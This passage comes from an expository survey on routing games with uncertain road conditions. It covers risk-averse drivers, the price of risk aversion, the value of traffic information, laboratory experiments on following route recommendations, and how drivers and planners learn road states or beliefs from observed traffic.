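The variance of a route's delay also depends on how the delays on its edges are correlated. In the earlier example of two bridges on one route, ice adds 1 to each crossing on half of all days. The variance of the total delay is 1 if both bridges freeze on the same days, 1/2 if they freeze independently, and 0 if they freeze on opposite days. Independence is a poor assumption when a single state, such as a storm, slows many roads at once. When delays are correlated, how much an edge adds to a route's variance depends on the other edges in the route, so drivers can no longer assign each edge its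 own cost.

### Why the standard deviation is harder

Variance is in squared minutes, which makes γ hard to interpret. The standard deviation is in minutes, and the mean plus a multiple of it is roughly the time a commuter would set aside to be late only rarely. But standard deviations do not add up along a route, even if the delays are independent.

Suppose γ = 1 and every trip crosses a river and then a railway. Drivers can cross the river by a bridge whose delay has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, or by a tunnel that always takes 3 minutes longer than the bridge's average. They can cross the railway at a level crossing whose delay has a standard deviation of 3 minutes, or by a flyover that always takes 2 minutes longer than the level crossing's average.

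| River | Railway | Extra mean time | Standard deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Level crossing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Bridge | Flyover | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tunnel | Level crossing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tunnel | Flyover | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The best routes take both risks or neither. For a driver who has used the bridge, the level crossing raises the standard deviation by only 1 minute, from 4 to 5, which is less than the 2 minutes the flyover adds. For a driver who has used the tunnel, it raises the standard deviation by 3 minutes, so the flyover is better. The level crossing therefore cannot be represented by a fixed cost in an ordinary game.

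The traffic on each edge is also no longer enough to identify an equilibrium. If half of the drivers take both risks and the other half take neither, nobody wants to switch. The traffic on every edge is the same if half combine the bridge with the flyover and half combine the tunnel with the level crossing, but then everyone wants to switch.

Nikolova and Stier-Moses report that an equilibrium still exists if the standard deviations change continuously with traffic. Finding one is harder. They knew of no polynomial-time method for finding even a single driver's best route, although they thought the problem was unlikely to be NP-hard.

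### The price of risk aversion

Nikolova and Stier-Moses define the price of risk aversion as the largest possible ratio of average travel time when drivers are risk averse to average travel time when they are risk neutral. Both averages use only mean travel times, because a planner cares about long-run averages. Unlike the price of anarchy, this ratio separates the effect of risk aversion from the effect of selfishness.

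The ratio depends on κ, the largest ratio of variance to mean on any edge at the risk-averse equilibrium. Suppose road 1 costs (1 + γκ)·x₁ with no variance, and road 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of κ. Risk-neutral drivers use both roads, and their trips take 1. Risk-averse drivers see a cost of 1 + γκ on road 2, so they all use road 1, and their trips take 1 + γκ. Without a limit on κ, caution could make trips arbitrarily long.

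On series-parallel networks, the price of risk aversion is exactly 1 + γκ. The upper bound follows from the property used earlier to show that C is concave on these networks. Let z be the risk-neutral equilibrium and x the risk-averse one. Some route P carries traffic under z on all of its edges, and each of these edges has at least as much traffic under z as under x. Hence

average time under x
≤ mean plus γ times variance of P under x
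≤ (1 + γκ) · mean time of P under x
≤ (1 + γκ) · mean time of P under z
= (1 + γκ) · average time under z.

The first step holds because no route has a lower risk-adjusted cost than the routes in use, and the last step holds because P is a lowest-cost route for risk-neutral drivers. In the two-road example with p = 1/2 and γ = 2, κ is 1/3, so the bound is 5/3, well above the actual ratio of 9/8.

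On Braess's network, risk aversion can add twice as much travel time. Take γ = 1 and a small number v. Let the two congested edges take 2v·x with no variance, let the other two outer edges have a mean of 1 and a variance of v, and let the connecting road always take 1 − v. Risk-neutral drivers split evenly between the outer routes, and their trips take 1 + v. Risk-averse drivers all take the connecting road to avoid the variable edges, and their trips take 1 + 3v. Since γκ = v, the ratio of the second time to the first approaches 1 + 2γκ as v shrinks, and Nikolova and Stier-Moses prove that no Braess network has a higher ratio.

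For general networks with one origin and one destination, the proof compares the two equilibria along a path that may follow some edges backwards. The path follows an edge forwards only if at least as many drivers use it in the risk-neutral equilibrium as in the risk-averse one, and backwards only if more drivers use it in the risk-averse equilibrium. Such a path always exists, and each forward stretch adds at most γκ to the ratio. On Braess's network, the worst path has two forward stretches, each on an outer edge, joined by the connecting road taken backwards. A path in a network with n nodes has at most n/2 forward stretches, so the ratio is at most 1 + γκ·n/2.

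In *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing*, Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2015) show that this bound cannot be improved when n is a power of two. They build their worst cases step by step from Braess's network. For the standard deviation, they prove the bound of 1 + 2γκ on a class of networks that includes series-parallel networks and Braess's, where κ is now the largest ratio of standard deviation to mean. They leave the question open for general networks.

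These bounds hold for cost functions of any shape, but grow with the network. Lianeas and colleagues also give a bound for affine mean costs that does not depend on the network, (1 + γκ)·4/3. The proof again freezes costs at the equilibrium x and moves drivers to another division y. On edges that gain drivers, the variance inflates the mean by a factor of at most 1 + γκ. On edges that lose drivers, leaving out the variance only understates the saving. The rest of the proof of the 4/3 bound then gives

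average time under x ≤ (1 + γκ) · average time under y + ¼ · average time under x.

Since y can be any division of traffic, the same bound applies to a comparison with the best division a planner could choose without knowing the state.

### When caution shortens trips

The price of risk aversion is a worst-case measure, and risk aversion can also reduce average travel time. In the two-road example with B = 1 and p = 0.2, risk-neutral drivers overuse road 1, which is usually better. They put 65% of traffic on it, and the average trip takes 0.85. With γ = 1, the share falls to 57% and the average to about 0.839, almost exactly what a planner who did not know the state could achieve. With γ = 2, the share is 49% and the average is 0.853, slightly worse than with risk-neutral drivers.

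On Braess's network with an uncertain connecting road, caution shortens trips by keeping drivers off that road. If the road costs 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, risk-neutral drivers put half of the traffic on it, and trips take 1.75 on average. Drivers with γ = 1 put only 1/8 of the traffic on it, and trips take about 1.54 on average. Whether caution lengthens or shortens trips therefore depends on whether the variable roads are the ones that selfish drivers already overuse.

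Yekkehkhany and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games*, find the same benefit in versions of Pigou's and Braess's networks with finitely many drivers. They consider three rules for choosing a route. The first uses the mean and variance of the delay, the second uses the average delay on the worst days, and the third picks the route most likely to be the fastest. In their version of Pigou's example, the narrow road is never slower on average than the long one. But when everyone uses the narrow road, the long one is faster 60% of the time, so drivers who follow the third rule start to switch to it. Yekkehkhany and Nagi prove that equilibria exist under all three rules, even if delays on different roads are correlated.

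### Drivers without probabilities

All of these rules require drivers to know how likely each state is, but a visitor may know only that a road is sometimes blocked. For such cases, Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in hindsight.

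In the two-road example with B = 1, drivers who follow Wald's rule always act as if p = 1. A quarter of them take road 1, and the average trip takes 1 + p/4. Even if road 1 is almost never blocked, three quarters of them still take road 2, and the average trip takes about 1 instead of 3/4.

Under Savage's rule, the regret of taking road 1 is greatest on a blocked day, at 2x₁ − 1/2, and the regret of taking road 2 is greatest on a clear day, at 3/2 − 2x₁. The two maximum regrets are equal at x₁ = 1/2, so drivers act as if p = 1/2, whatever its true value. Their average trip takes 3/4 + p/2, the same as for risk-neutral drivers who know p, but this is a coincidence of this example.

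*Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (Meir and Parkes, 2014) applies both rules to uncertainty about the amount of traffic. In its model, a driver who sees traffic x on an edge thinks the real amount could be anywhere from x/r to r·x, where r is at least 1. Under Wald's rule, the driver plans for r·x, so an edge with cost a·x + b appears to cost r·a·x + b. With r = 2 this is 2a·x + b, and as the first section explained, the equilibrium for these costs is the system optimum. In Pigou's example, drivers who plan for twice the traffic they see stop joining the narrow road once it carries half of them.

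The price of anarchy for affine costs thus falls from 4/3 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 2. For larger r it rises again, and Meir and Parkes show that it lies between r²/(4(r − 1)) and r/2. At r = 4 the lower bound is 4/3, so fear of traffic can make routing at least as inefficient as selfishness does at r = 1. Under Savage's rule, the ratio for networks like Pigou's also falls at first, but reaches 1 only at r = 2 + √3, or about 3.7.

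The benefit depends on what drivers fear. Fear of traffic raises the apparent slope of every road, which works like a congestion toll, whereas fear of a blockage raises only the apparent offset of the road that might be blocked. If drivers differ in r, each group still has an ordinary cost function, but the function differs between groups. Meir and Parkes construct an example with three parallel roads where such drivers can keep switching roads in an endless cycle.

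### What news is worth to cautious drivers

Once drivers know the state, all of these rules lead to the same traffic. With full revelation in the two-road example, trips therefore take 0.85 on average if p = 0.2 and 1 if p = 1/2. What changes is the average without news:

| How drivers choose | Share on road 1, p = 0.2 | Average trip, p = 0.2 | Share on road 1, p = 0.5 | Average trip, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
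| Lowest mean | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean plus variance, γ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.839 | 0.375 | 1.031 |
| Mean plus variance, γ = 2 | 0.49 | 0.853 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| Least bad worst case | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1 |

News that does not help risk-neutral drivers can thus shorten the trips of cautious ones, because it removes the uncertainty that kept them off road 1. But at p = 0.2 and γ = 1, it lengthens the average trip from 0.839 to 0.85, because informed drivers go back to overusing road 1. With risk-averse drivers, full revelation is therefore not always the best public signal for average travel time, even on two parallel roads. The news still lowers the drivers' own measure, the mean plus the variance of travel time. This is 0.93 for every trip without the news and at most 0.89 with it, even when the difference between clear and blocked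 days counts as risk.

Drivers who guard against the worst case respond only to news that rules out a state. The radio station from the first section is sometimes silent when road 1 is blocked, so its silence never reassures these drivers. They would benefit more from a station that announced "clear" on only half of the clear days but never when road 1 was blocked. With p = 0.2, such a station would cut their average travel time from 1.05 to 0.95.

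Caution also makes drivers less willing to follow recommendations. In the earlier example with p = 1/2, where recommendations achieve the system optimum, a risk-neutral driver told to take road 1 saves 1/16 on average by complying. But given that advice, the travel time on road 1 has a variance of about 0.132, compared with 0.015 on road 2. If γ is above 8/15, the driver prefers road 2, and recommendations can no longer achieve the system optimum.

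Some drivers may ignore small differences in expected travel time. If nobody switches roads to save less than some amount ε, many divisions of traffic are stable. With B = 1, an even split remains stable for every p within ε of 1/2. A forecast that raises p from 0.5 to 0.55 may then not change anyone's route, even if everyone hears and believes it.

### Experiments on informing drivers

In the laboratory, experimenters can set the true probabilities and costs, so they can directly compare predicted and actual traffic. Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, derived predictions for two routes whose capacities vary at random. Telling drivers about conditions before they leave raises total expected cost if the routes have different travel times when empty, costs rise at an increasing rate with traffic, and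 the capacities always rise and fall together. If the capacities vary independently, the same information lowers total expected cost.

Information can raise the average cost of a trip. Suppose road 1 costs s·x₁² and road 2 costs s·x₂² + 1, where s is 1 on good days and 3 on bad days, with equal probability. Informed drivers all take road 1 on good days, when trips cost 1. On bad days, 2/3 of them take it and trips cost 4/3, so the average is 7/6. Uninformed drivers put 3/4 of traffic on road 1 every day, and their trips cost only 9/8 on average. Because both roads change together, drivers cannot learn from the news that one has become better than the other, but they still change routes in response to it. When the capacities vary independently, drivers also learn from the news which road is in better condition.

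In a companion paper, Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) adapted the model to a finite number of drivers and tested it in a laboratory. Participants chose routes with and without information, under different capacity scenarios, and were paid according to their performance. The results supported both predictions, including the harmful effect of information. Earnings were also lower for participants who changed routes more often. This does not show that switching reduced earnings, because people who are doing badly may also switch more.

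In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, the experiment in which informing everyone was harmful only at first, Noussair and Qiao studied uncertainty about other drivers instead of road conditions. Six participants chose between two routes, and none, half or all of them received information about past traffic (Noussair and Qiao, 2025, *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*). The payoffs imply that one route cost as much as the number of people on it and the other cost twice that number. In equilibrium, four people take the first route and two take the second, so everyone has a cost of 4. This split also minimises the total cost.

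To explain the early losses, Noussair and Qiao simulated players who learn from past payoffs. When all players were informed, they tended to move to the better route together and overcrowd it. The swings were smaller when only half were informed. At the best setting of the model in each case, the average cost over 40 rounds was 4.59 with nobody informed, 4.09 with half informed and 4.12 with everyone informed. A single informed player could save more than 1.5 per round, but a player gained nothing from information if three or more of the others already had it. This matches the theory for unequal information, in which an information service becomes less valuable as more people use it. These figures come from simulations, so by themselves they are weak evidence of how people react to news of an accident.

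### Experiments on following recommendations

Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested whether people follow recommendations that theory says they should follow. They recruited 34 students at the University of Southern California and analysed data from 33, each of whom made 100 choices among three routes. In each round, one of five states occurred, and the computer recommended a route using the obedient rule with the lowest average cost, which was about 13% below the cost for uninformed drivers.

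Participants took part one at a time, with simulated traffic based partly on earlier participants' choices. Before choosing, they saw the recommendation, forecast travel times in each state, and a rating out of 5 that stood for other users' opinions of the recommendations. After the trip, they saw the actual travel times and gave a new rating.

Theory predicted that the rating would rise to 5 and that everyone would eventually comply. The rating started at 2.5 and ended close to 4.67 for the later participants, and people followed about 87% of all recommendations. A line fitted to the data predicts 99% compliance at a rating of 5. There was less support for the prediction that people would rate the app according to how much time they lost by following it. Across all 3,300 choices, Zhu and Savla found no good relationship between ratings and lost time, and a moderate one appeared only after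 they excluded about half of the data.

This is weak evidence that selfish drivers follow advice. The instructions told participants to follow the advice with a probability proportional to the rating, and part of their pay depended on how closely their choices resembled those of earlier participants, not on their travel times. The rating slider also started at 5, and 24 of the 33 participants gave the top rating to at least half of their trips. The experiment does show that people will keep following an app with a good reputation if they have little reason not to.

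Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, gave participants a stronger reason to think for themselves. Groups of five, reshuffled after every round, chose between an option worth 30 or 10 points with equal probability and a shared option worth 30 − 5X points, where X was the number of people who chose it. As in the two-road example, the uncertain option never gets congested, while the certain one does. Without any intervention, the model predicts that two people choose the shared option, and the observed average was 1.87.

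In the good state, when the uncertain option was worth 30, the planner recommended it to everyone. In the bad state, the planner recommended the shared option to two people and the uncertain option to the other three. Full compliance would have been optimal in both states. In another treatment, a fee of 5 points on the shared option was meant to leave only one person choosing it.

| Treatment | Predicted number on the shared option | Observed number |
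|---|---|---|
| No intervention, both states | 2 | 1.87 |
| Recommendations, bad state | 2 | 2.49 |
| Fee, bad state | 1 | 1.38 |

Participants followed 75% of the recommendations, but in the bad state more of them chose the shared option than the average of 1.73 who chose it without advice. About 27% of those told to avoid it chose it anyway. Lu interprets this as a gamble that others would comply and leave the shared option uncrowded.

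Caution could explain it equally well, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Someone told to take the uncertain option can infer that the state is good with probability 5/8, so this option is worth 22.5 points on average. If everyone else complies, the shared option gives this person 25 points in the good state and 15 in the bad state, or 21.25 on average. A risk-neutral person should therefore comply, but the gain is only 1.25 points, and the shared option's payoff varies half as much. Even mild risk aversion is enough to make the shared option the better choice, just as risk aversion made drivers reject the advice to take road 1 in the two-road example.

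Lu concludes that the recommendations reduced welfare, but the average numbers do not clearly support this. At these averages, the payoff formula gives a group total of 69.6 points in the bad state without advice and 68.8 with it, out of a maximum of 70. In the good state, the share choosing the shared option fell from about 38% to 26% after the interventions, which would raise the total by about 10 points. The recommendations could still have reduced welfare if the numbers varied widely around their averages.

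Lu also takes the similar baseline choices in both states as a sign that people ignored the state. But the paper describes the state as hidden until after the choice in one place and as displayed beforehand in another. If participants could not see the state, the theory predicts similar choices. If they could, it predicts nobody on the shared option in the good state and four people in the bad state, which the baseline results contradict.

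### How people treat unreliable routes

A model with a fixed γ assumes that information changes drivers' beliefs but not their attitude to risk. Several studies suggest that it changes both. In a laboratory experiment, *Which road do I take?*, participants chose repeatedly between two routes. In the short run, those with real-time information took more risks than those without it and were more sensitive to variability in travel times. Uninformed participants relied mostly on their most recent trips. If this holds on real roads, a planner who measures risk aversion in uninformed drivers will misjudge how they respond to an app that gives real-time information.

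Other laboratory results are mixed. *The Effect of Real-Time Information on Travelers’ Route Choice Behaviors* describes a 2006 experiment by Avineri and Prashker, in which telling people the mean travel time of a fast but risky route made them more likely to choose another one. In a 2008 experiment by Ben-Elia and colleagues, real-time information on the range of travel times made people take more risks, especially if they had little experience of the routes. Participants in both experiments did not affect each other's travel times, so the experiments measured how individuals respond to information but not the traffic that would result.

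Studies on real roads lack this control over conditions. Zhang and Levinson, in *Determinants of Route Choice and Value of Traveler Information*, ran a field experiment and argue that saving time is only one of the benefits of information, and perhaps not the most important. Wang and Rakha (2020), in *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information*, observed drivers choosing between a faster, less reliable route and a slower, more reliable one. Drivers new to the routes were more attracted to the faster one, but became more willing to take the reliable one as they gained experience. The effect of information also differed widely between drivers and between trips, so a single γ may poorly describe even drivers who do weigh mean travel time against risk.

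## Learning road conditions from past trips

The earlier sections took drivers' prior as given. In practice, drivers form it from their own trips or from travel times that others share through a navigation app. Learning is easiest to study when the state stays the same from day to day, as with a new road whose capacity nobody knows. Even then, drivers may never find out the state, because they learn only about roads that somebody uses.

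### A public belief that changes every day

*Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games* (Wu and Amin, 2019) studies a routing game that drivers repeat every day with the same total traffic. Each day has four steps.

1. An information system, such as a navigation app, announces the current public belief about the state.
2. Drivers divide themselves among the routes according to the equilibrium for that belief.
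3. The system observes the traffic and the travel time on every road in use. Travel times include random noise with a normal distribution.
4. The system updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

Drivers take the best route for today and ignore what a trip on another route could teach them.

Suppose that road 1 in the two-road example is either permanently clear or permanently blocked. Let z be the observed travel time on road 1 minus x₁, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. On a clear road z is pure noise, and on a blocked road it is B plus noise. Each observation multiplies the odds of a blockage, p/(1 − p), by

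exp((B·z − B²/2)/σ²).

With B = 1, some drivers take road 1 whatever the belief, so the system gets a new observation every day. If the road is clear, the odds of a blockage are typically multiplied by about 0.61 each day, even when σ is 1, as large as the delay. Starting from p = 1/2, the believed probability of a blockage typically falls below 1% within ten days.

### Where learning stops

Wu and Amin prove that the belief and the traffic both converge with probability 1. The belief converges because, as with any signal, the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs equals today's belief, and a sequence with this property that stays between 0 and 1 cannot keep swinging back and forth.

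At the resting point, the traffic is an equilibrium for the belief, and drivers are right about the average travel time on every road they use. They may still be wrong about the other roads, and no further observations will correct these errors.

With B = 3, nobody takes road 1 once p is at least 1/2. The system then observes only road 2, where travel times are the same in both states, so p never changes again. If road 1 is blocked, this does no harm, because drivers who knew would avoid it too. If it is clear, every trip takes 3/2 forever, instead of the 3/4 it would take if drivers knew.

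Drivers who start out optimistic can also end up in this position after a run of unusually slow trips. Suppose p starts at 0.2 and changes only a little each day. Learning then ends either with near certainty that the road is clear or with p at about 1/2, where drivers stop using it. The average of the final beliefs must be 0.2, so drivers abandon the road with probability 0.4. The road is actually clear in half of these cases, so a clear road has a 1/4 chance of being abandoned. This chance is smaller if single observations are more informative.

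Drivers can learn about an empty road only if the state also affects a road in use. For example, if the same storm damage slows both roads, drivers on road 2 can work out what has happened to road 1.

Wu and Amin show that on series-parallel networks, trips at a resting point take at least as long as they would if drivers knew the state. As in the earlier proofs for these networks, they use a route that drivers take at the resting point and that has no more traffic on any edge in the equilibrium for the true state than at the resting point. Every trip at the resting point takes as long as this route. In the equilibrium for the true state, the route takes no longer than it does at the resting point, and no trip takes longer than the route.

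On Braess's network with an uncertain connecting road, drivers can be better off not learning the road's condition. If they start out too pessimistic to try it, they never discover that it takes no time to cross, and learning this would lengthen their trips.

*Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) extends the convergence result to games with finitely many players who may adjust their strategies gradually. It also examines when a resting point survives small experiments with strategies. If each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, trying strategies close to the current ones is a sufficient test. In the two-road example, the belief p = 0.6 fits the observations only while road 1 is completely empty, so a few cars on it would reveal its condition.

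### Busy days

An increase in total traffic can also put cars on a road that drivers usually avoid. With B = 3 and total traffic d, some drivers take road 1 if 3p is below d + 1/2. At p = 0.6, this happens when d is above 1.3. On a day with d = 1.5, drivers put 0.1 of traffic on road 1 and expect either road to take 1.9. Road 1 actually takes 0.1 or 3.1, so everyone knows the state from then on.

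Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020), in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games*, study this effect in a model in which total traffic varies at random from day to day. Each day brings a new generation of drivers, who know the traffic and travel times of all previous days. Travel times contain no noise. Macault and colleagues distinguish two outcomes:

- Strong learning means that the belief converges to the truth.
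- Weak learning means that traffic eventually divides as it would if drivers knew the state.

In the example with B = 3 and constant traffic of 1, drivers who permanently avoid a blocked road achieve weak but not strong learning.

For series-parallel networks on which every road's cost grows without limit as traffic approaches its capacity, they prove that weak learning occurs if total traffic can come arbitrarily close to the network's capacity, and strong learning occurs if it can take any value from zero up to that capacity. On such networks, no road loses traffic as demand grows, and every road eventually gets some. Strong learning needs the whole range because a road may cost the same in both states when traffic is light and differ only when it is heavy, or the reverse, so drivers have to observe the road at a level of traffic where the costs differ.

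Their counterexamples show why the other conditions matter. Suppose one of two parallel roads costs 1 − e⁻ˣ, which never exceeds 1, and the other costs x or x + 10 with equal probability. The expected cost of the uncertain road is at least 5, so drivers never take it, however heavy the traffic. If the first road instead costs x and the second x or x + a, drivers try the second road only when total traffic exceeds a/2. If traffic never reaches that level, they learn nothing about the second road.

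Macault and colleagues use the same two roads to compare their model with Wu and Amin's. If traffic is always a/4, drivers never use the uncertain road, however long they observe noisy travel times on the other road. If traffic has an exponential distribution with the same mean, it exceeds a/2 on about 13.5% of days, so drivers typically discover the state within about a week.

On Braess's network, even extreme demand may not help, because the connecting road can lose traffic as demand grows. In another of their examples, this road costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the outer edges cost x and 1. All the fixed costs also have a tiny slope, which the figures here leave out. Uninformed drivers don't use the connecting road at any level of demand. If the road were free, drivers who knew this would use it whenever total traffic was below 2. Compared with uninformed drivers, they would save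 time when traffic was below 2/3 and lose time when it was between 2/3 and 2.

Macault and colleagues also state that every network that is not series-parallel has costs for which weak learning fails under every distribution of demand. Their proof does not quite establish this, because it uses a road whose cost differs between the states only at traffic levels the road never reaches. Knowing the state would not change anyone's route, so only strong learning fails. A small change to the previous example repairs the argument on Braess's network. If the outer edges that cost 1 cost 1 + x instead, uninformed drivers still never use the connecting road, but drivers who knew it was free would use it at every level of demand.

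*Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) reports considerable variation in demand in data from Ann Arbor, and evidence that drivers learn from day to day. Ordinary variation may still be too small to get drivers to use a road they believe is bad. At p = 0.9 in the two-road example, traffic would have to be more than 2.2 times its normal level for that to happen.

### Drivers who experiment

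With B = 3 and p = 0.6, a driver who tries the empty road 1 expects the trip to take 1.8 instead of 1.5, a loss of 0.3. The road is clear with probability 0.4, and if everyone knew that it was clear, each trip would be shorter by 0.75. One driver's loss of 0.3 on one day would therefore save every driver an average of 0.3 on every later day. But if an app publishes the result, the driver who tried the road gains no more from it than anyone else, so each driver would rather let somebody else go first.

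Drivers who learn only from their own trips have more reason to experiment, because they keep the benefit. Suppose that road 1 is clear, that one trip is enough to find this out, and that newcomers start with p = 0.6. If a share z of drivers have tried road 1 and stayed on it, each of them saves s = 3/2 − 2z per day. A newcomer who tries it saves s on that day and every later day if it is clear, and loses 3/2 once if it is blocked. Let β be the weight that a driver gives to tomorrow's travel time relative to today's. Trying the road is worthwhile if

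0.4·s/(1 − β) > 0.6·3/2,

that is, if s is above 2.25·(1 − β). Newcomers keep trying road 1 until the saving falls to this level. With β = 0.9, about 64% of drivers end up on road 1, and with β = 0.99 about 74%. As β approaches 1, the share approaches 3/4, the equilibrium for drivers who know the road is clear. If β is below 1/3, nobody ever tries it.

Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, study a model in which travellers learn about delays from their own trips and new travellers replace those who leave. They prove that as travellers become more patient and stay longer, steady-state traffic approaches a Wardrop equilibrium. Because the delays depend on how many travellers experiment, which depends on their patience, they show that a patient traveller's loss from not knowing the delays becomes small for all possible delays at once. When average delays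 are affine, total travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum plus an error that vanishes as patience increases. With fixed tolls equal to the delay that each traveller imposes on others, total travel time approaches the optimum.

Their theorem requires priors that spread smoothly over all possible distributions of delays. It does not cover the example above, which has only two possible states, although traffic there converges anyway. Fudenberg and He also construct a prior that puts positive probability on a single possibility, and show that a person with this prior who chooses optimally can stay with an inferior option forever.

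### Apps, sensors and hidden reports

When road conditions keep changing, drivers have to keep experimenting. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) models drivers who arrive one at a time and choose between a safe road and several risky ones. Each risky road switches at random between good and bad conditions. Drivers report hazards to an app, which shares the reports with later drivers.

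Drivers who care only about their own trip underuse a risky road when recent reports are bad and overuse it when they are good. Li and Duan prove that the total discounted cost can be more than 1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)) times the optimum, where ρ is the discount factor and λ is the probability that a driver arrives in a given period. This bound is 10 when ρ = 0.9 and a driver arrives in every period, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

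Li and Duan's remedy is for the app to show the latest reports only when drivers would otherwise overuse the risky roads, and to hide them when drivers would avoid those roads too much. A driver who cannot see that the last traveller met ice must judge the road by its long-run record, which may be good enough for the driver to try it. This keeps the ratio below 1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)/2), which is about 1.82 in the same case and never more than 2. They show that an earlier scheme for hiding information would leave the ratio unbounded here.

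Wu and Amin suggest that a planner can also obtain the missing information by installing sensors, sending teams to drive the unused roads, or offering drivers incentives to use them. In the two-road example with B = 3 and p = 0.6, a payment worth slightly more than 0.3 would persuade a few drivers to try road 1.

An imperfect outside signal can be enough to get drivers to take road 1, and their trips then provide the missing evidence about its condition. Suppose the radio station from the first section issues a warning on 90% of days if road 1 is blocked and on 10% of days if it is clear. After one day without a warning, p falls from 0.6 to 1/7, and 54% of drivers take road 1.

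### Inferring the prior from traffic

An observer can also try to infer what drivers believe from the routes they choose. A planner who misjudges those beliefs may send the wrong signals. In *Inferring the prior in routing games using public signalling*, Verbree and Cherukuri consider a traffic information system that knows the costs in each state and its own signalling rule, but not the drivers' common prior. The state again changes from day to day, and the system observes the traffic that follows each signal.

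Two routes i and j that are both in use after a signal s must have the same expected cost, so

Σ μ(θ)·P(s | θ)·(cᵢ(θ) − cⱼ(θ)) = 0,

where the costs are those at the observed traffic. Bayes' rule would also divide every term by the total probability of the signal, but this does not affect an equation whose right-hand side is zero. The equation is therefore linear in the unknown prior μ. With m states, the system needs m − 1 independent equations of this kind, because the probabilities also add up to 1.

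In the two-road example with B = 1, one observation without any signal is enough. Since x₁ = 3/4 − p/2,

p = 3/2 − 2x₁.

If 65% of drivers take road 1, they believe that it is blocked with probability p = 0.2. This belief can also be inferred from traffic after a radio warning. If about 40.4% of drivers then take road 1, their posterior probability that it is blocked is 0.69, or odds of 2.25. A warning is nine times as likely on a blocked day as on a clear one, so their prior odds were 2.25/9 = 0.25, which again gives p = 0.2.

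With B = 3, the formula becomes p = 1/2 − 2x₁/3, but it holds only if some drivers take road 1. An empty road 1 shows only that p is at least 1/2. The system can then send a reassuring message, "probably clear", that is more likely on clear days than on blocked ones. Verbree and Cherukuri give an algorithm that adjusts such a message until the traffic identifies the prior. If the true prior is p = 0.8, the algorithm goes through these steps:

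| How many times likelier the message is on clear days | Posterior probability of a blockage | Share on road 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The share of 0.25 implies a posterior of 1/3, so the posterior odds are 1/2. Multiplying these by 8 gives prior odds of 4, so p = 0.8. If the message overshoots and drivers again reveal nothing, the algorithm tries a ratio halfway between the last two useful limits.

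Observing traffic on several roads does not always reveal drivers' prior beliefs. In an example by Verbree and Cherukuri with four parallel roads and two possible states, drivers who think the states are equally likely use only the two roads whose costs are the same in both. Small changes in belief do not change this traffic. A message that shifts drivers' posterior probabilities for the two states to 1/3 and 2/3 leads them to use a road with an uncertain cost, and a single observation of traffic then reveals the prior.

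With more than two states, they use messages that each leave drivers unsure between only two states, so each observation gives the ratio of those two states' prior probabilities. They prove that a suitable set of m messages always exists if at least two states have different equilibria, and that the algorithm finds one in finitely many steps. These messages still work if the prior changes slightly.

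### What the observer has to assume

The inference depends on how drivers choose. In the previous section's example with B = 1, p = 1/2 and γ = 2, an observer who thought the cautious drivers were risk neutral would infer p = 1. The observer could detect the mistake from a second observation, because 61% of these drivers take road 1 when the radio is silent, which would imply a prior of about 0.78 instead.

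Groups of drivers may also have different priors. Verbree and Cherukuri show how a system that knows each group's prior but not its size can infer the sizes from traffic after enough different signals. However, they assume that each group splits across routes as if all drivers shared its belief. In an equilibrium, each group would respond to the other groups' traffic, and the method could fail badly.

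For example, with B = 1, suppose a quarter of drivers believe p = 0.2 and the rest believe p = 0.8. In equilibrium, all the optimists take road 1, and enough pessimists join them to bring its total share to 0.35. The share would also be 0.35 if everyone were a pessimist, so the observer would conclude that there were no optimists.

A planner who deals with a single person learns less from each observation, because that person's choice of road shows only whether their belief is above or below some cut-off. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) shows that a designer can still learn the prior from actions over repeated rounds. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) extends the approach to a receiver whose belief may be wrong and who may try to mislead the designer. The designer uses binary search, choosing in each round a signal that would make the receiver indifferent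 at some cut-off belief. The receiver's action then rules out beliefs on one side of that cut-off.

One driver among many has no reason to mislead the planner, but a delivery company that uses the same app every day might pretend to distrust a road in order to get better information about it. Li and Lin's designer therefore waits a fixed number of rounds before using what it learns from an action. A receiver who cares less about the future than the present then gains little from a deception that makes it worse off now. After T rounds, the designer's average loss, compared with a designer who knows the receiver's belief, is at most of order log²T/T. Estimating the prior from how often each state occurs would be slower, with an average loss of at least order 1/√T, and would not work for a receiver whose belief differs from the true frequencies.

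*Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* analyses laboratory data on route choice. A model of learning from one day to the next explains much of the variation in choices when participants receive no information, but it no longer fits when they receive information during the trip. Someone who estimated drivers' beliefs before an app began providing such information therefore could not assume that the same rule connects beliefs to traffic afterwards.
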